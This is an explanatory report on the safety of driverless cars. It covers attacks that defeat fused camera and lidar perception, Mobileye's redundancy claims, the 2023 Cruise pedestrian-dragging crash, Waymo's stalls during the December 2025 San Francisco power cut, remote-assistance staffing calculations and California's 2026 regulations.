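Researchers have also caused shared errors through deliberate attacks, making physical objects that both camera and lidar software miss. Tian and colleagues describe earlier work in which misleading camera and lidar data together made a driving system fail to detect objects and crash.

These results disprove the idea that a fused system is safe as long as its sensors work on different physical principles. One object can trigger weaknesses in the software for both sensors, even when the sensors work normally. The results do not show how often ordinary objects have this effect, because the researchers searched for objects that would. Ordinary objects that do could be extremely rare.

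They also do not show that Mobileye's two channels would fail together. An object designed to deceive cameras and lidar might not affect the radar in the second channel, and each channel has to detect the object by itself. An attacker would have to defeat both channels and the rule that chooses between them. That may be harder than defeating one fused system, but separation alone does not make it impossible. Only tests against the complete design could show whether such an attack would work.

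### On the road in 2026

Volkswagen's robotaxi company, MOIA, uses Mobileye's driving technology, according to InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*. In July 2026, MOIA was offering free rides in Hamburg in electric vans with safety operators on board, and planned to start in the United States later that year (Popa, 2026, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*). Herger (2026), in *Wayve In, Mobileye Out?*, asks whether Volkswagen will replace Mobileye with the British company Wayve, but does not report a decision.

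Mobileye also plans to launch its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027, according to Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*. Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports a first fleet of about 100 cars and a target of roughly 17,000 within five years. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that the company is adding a slower layer of software to interpret the wider situation. If this layer guides the whole car, it could correct mistakes that both channels make, but it would also be another part that both channels share.

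Mobileye's *True Redundancy* claims that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate each channel, while a fused system would need hundreds of millions. That data can be used to estimate how often each channel fails, but not how often both fail together. The company's large collection of recordings from customers' cars is also of limited use for this, because most of it comes from cars with cameras but no lidar.

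The planned fleets would provide better evidence, though slowly. If 100 cars each drive ten hours a day, they cover 365,000 hours a year. A camera channel that fails once in 10,000 hours would fail about 36 times, which is too few to show that the other channel also fails in only one in 5,000 of those cases. A fleet of 17,000 cars would record about 6,200 camera failures a year. Supporting the claim with 95 percent confidence would still take nearly two and a half years without a joint failure, and any major change to the software could require starting the count again.

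## San Francisco, 2023 and 2025: when the fallback fails as well

A driverless car will sometimes reach a scene in which it can't continue normally, however it combines its sensors. It then needs a fallback, such as stopping where it is, pulling over, or asking a remote human what to do. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car dragged an injured pedestrian along the road while carrying out its fallback. In December 2025, another fallback left cars standing at junctions during a power cut in the city.

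### What each fallback needs

None of the three is safe everywhere, and each depends on information about the scene.

| Fallback | What has to be known |
|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Whether traffic behind can stop too, and whether the car would block a junction, a railway crossing or an ambulance |
| Pull over | Where there is a free space, whether the path to it is clear, and whether anyone is beside or under the car |
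| Ask a remote human | What the cameras show of the problem, over a working data link, with a person free to answer |

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, chose a car's fallback partly by how much of the car still worked. A car with a moderate fault pulled over. A car that had lost part of its main driving system slowed gradually and steered away from places such as junctions, and a car that had lost all of it stopped quickly in its lane. This approach suits broken parts, because pulling over takes the most driving ability, but it gives no protection when every part works and the software is wrong about the scene.

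Engineers call the result of a successful fallback a minimal risk condition. As Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal.

### A pedestrian thrown into the car's lane

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside was driving through the junction of Market and Fifth Streets, with a Nissan in the lane to its left. A woman had stepped into the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

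Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published the review with many passages blacked out, but the timeline is still readable. The times in the table are seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 miles an hour |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software begins to lose track of her |
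| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop the car |
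| 8.8 | The car stops, with the pedestrian still underneath |

In the seven seconds between the car's two stops, it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

The software had tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly, and almost two seconds before they collided, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it compared those paths only with the Cruise car's route, not with each other. Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived.

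Exponent's own calculation suggests that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her, although Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to. Braking that began 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, and that moment came 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. The stronger criticism is that the car drove on after hitting her. Exponent agrees with the critics that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have continued without investigating.

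### Why the car pulled over with her underneath

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how serious it was and chose a response. For a frontal collision with a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay there. The software treated a side collision as less severe, so the car would move to the outermost lane and stop there.

The collision software used the object's last tracked position to work out which side of the car had been hit. Just before impact, the car's own body hid most of the woman from its lidars, which could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software recorded a side collision.

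Even then, the car should have stayed still, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the location as a place to stop. If either the car's position estimate or the map had been correct, the car would have stayed where it first stopped, and the dragging would not have happened.

Cruise's collision software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so losing the label "pedestrian" did not change its response. This was far more cautious than Uber's treatment of unknown objects in Tempe. But the software had no comparable protection against getting an object's position wrong. The car tracked the tumbling person unreliably, which delayed the braking and then led the software to choose the wrong fallback. A collision system like this could work well in ordinary crashes and still fail often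 in crashes that follow a tracking failure.

The car braked before impact because it had detected occupied space ahead, which did not require recognising or tracking a person. It ended the pull-over because the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, as the woman's body resisted the car's motion. The software never identified the cause, but Koopman notes that the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if it had not stopped. The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

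### Five seconds from human help

Cruise also had remote staff in Arizona. The car contacted them immediately, and they were connected within five seconds of the impact. One remembered that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another said the car was already pulling over. The car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again.

Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if it holds up traffic. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that such a rule could have prevented the dragging. The car would have held up a city street for a few seconds. Koopman suspects that public anger about stranded robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly, though the investigation did not establish this.

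However, remote staff would have needed a good view of the crash. The first video the car sent them lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. They apparently reported a "minor collision", and Cruise's incident team rated the crash low severity for about two hours. Someone who had watched a person land on the bonnet would probably have told the car to stay still, but the confusion after the crash is a reason not to assume that remote staff are infallible.

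On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because the state's regulator said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company briefed officials the day after the crash. In those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor connection, but did not mention what the car did after the impact. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. NHTSA said the collision system might wrongly make a car pull over after a crash. Cruise says it updated the software to fix the underlying problems, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the update had been properly tested on a large driverless fleet.

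### The power cut of 20 December 2025

Waymo's cars waited for human confirmation, which caused problems during a power cut in 2025. A substation fire cut electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of the junction.

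According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. They had worked in smaller power cuts, and its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the requests came in what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike", and cars stood still while they waited for an answer.

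At a hearing in January, Waymo refused to say how many of its cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the figures to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest; the city puts that number at up to 64.

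Some cars stopped in ordinary congestion or behind another vehicle rather than at a dark signal, so Waymo argues that the total overstates the company's effect on traffic. The total also understates how serious some stops were, because it counts a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop equally. Waymo did not publish the stops' lengths or locations.

Waymo had noticed dark traffic signals by noon but says it had no notable difficulty until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above normal. It suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. Cars remained on the streets because they still had to get past the dark junctions to park or return to a depot. The city received most of its reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m.

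### Why 20 remote staff can be plenty or far too few

A remote centre is cheap because cars rarely need help at the same time. Suppose a company has 600 cars, each requests help once an hour at a random moment, and a request takes a minute on average to answer. On average, ten staff are busy. If the company employs 20, a car has only about a 1 in 270 chance of having to wait, according to a standard formula for call centres.

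Now suppose 300 of the cars encounter dark traffic signals at the same moment because of a power cut. Twenty staff can answer 20 cars a minute, so the last 20 cars wait 14 minutes for help. To start on every request within a minute, the company would need 150 staff.

The lights also stay dark, so the cars keep asking. If each car drives for 10 minutes between requests, the 300 cars would ask about 27 questions a minute with no queue, and the staff can answer 20. The queue grows until the waiting itself slows the requests to 20 a minute. If w is the time a car stands still for each request, including the answer, this happens when

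300 / (10 + w) = 20,

so w is 5 minutes. At any moment, 100 of the 300 cars are standing at a junction. This ignores requests from the rest of the fleet and the way stalled cars hold up others, both of which would make matters worse. Images from the power cut showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and an analysis from Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, notes that staff may struggle to undo such a jam if they handle each car separately. Sometimes one car has to move before another can.

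The requests were not independent, because the power cut gave hundreds of cars with the same software the same problem. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) shows how to calculate staffing when requests arrive in batches. In its main case, one car sends many questions at once about how a scene might develop, but the method also covers batches with other causes, such as disasters. If the 600 hourly requests in the example came in groups of 19, an average of ten staff would still be needed at once, but the typical variation around that average would rise from about three to ten.

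Daw and colleagues nevertheless find remote centres much more efficient than a safety driver in every car. The example supports this finding, since even 150 staff are a quarter of the 600 drivers the fleet would otherwise need. But a company would have to pay most of those 150 to wait for a rare emergency. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If each car sent a request only once in 30 minutes of driving, the 300 cars would send fewer than 10 a minute, and 20 staff could keep up.

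### The emergency hotline was overloaded too

When a stalled car blocks a fire engine, emergency workers have another backup, a telephone line to Waymo. The same power cut overwhelmed that line as well. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the fire, police and emergency departments, reports that dispatchers called the line 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers were also handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day.

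A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance that the city had sent at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue, although the city had twice sent companies an electronic message telling them to avoid the area. A third was in the way at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., long before requests for confirmation surged, so the queue of requests cannot explain every obstruction. Stalled cars also delayed public transport, in one case for 41 minutes.

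SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency believes this is an undercount because staff put the emergency ahead of paperwork, but acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Waymo had some warning. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, until the mayor texted the company.

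### Waymo's remedies and later jams

Waymo made two changes that address the causes. An internal alert now reports a sudden rise in questions about dead signals, which could save much of the hour between the surge and the suspension. Staff can also mark a region as having a power cut, and cars there ask for confirmation less often. This shortens the queue by reducing requests, as the capacity example suggests, but it also removes some human checks when junctions are most disorderly. Waymo is relying on its software to handle dead signals well enough without those checks.

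On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power, and crews had to tow them. On 18 November, several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Both incidents show that a single local event can still immobilise several cars at once, but they don't show whether the remedy for dark signals works.

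Waymo responded earlier to the flood. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company had followed the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at about 11 a.m. With fewer cars on the road, fewer need help at the same time. But this requires a forecast, and earthquakes come without one. An earthquake could also cut the mobile network, and then remote staff couldn't help, however many there were. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after the mistakes in the power cut, regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

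### California's rules in 2026

California adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026, and its emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main requirements:

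- Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds.
- Local officials can close an area to driverless cars electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
- Remote drivers and assistants must meet standards for training and qualifications.
- Companies must report cases in which a car becomes immobilised.

Police can also issue a notice to the company when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

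Under the 30-second limit, a company could no longer lawfully leave a dispatcher on hold on the hotline for 53 minutes. The department's list sets no such limit for answering requests from the cars, although the backlog of those requests is what stalled them. The power to close an area also may not clear it quickly. A company can send the order to leave within two minutes, but a car waiting for confirmation at a dark signal may be unable to obey until someone answers.

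San Francisco has asked the state to go further by requiring companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules in that proceeding. It also opposed a required response time for passengers who call for support, because staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars need less help. That reasoning holds on an ordinary day, but in December the number of staff Waymo needed depended on how many of its cars met the same problem at once.
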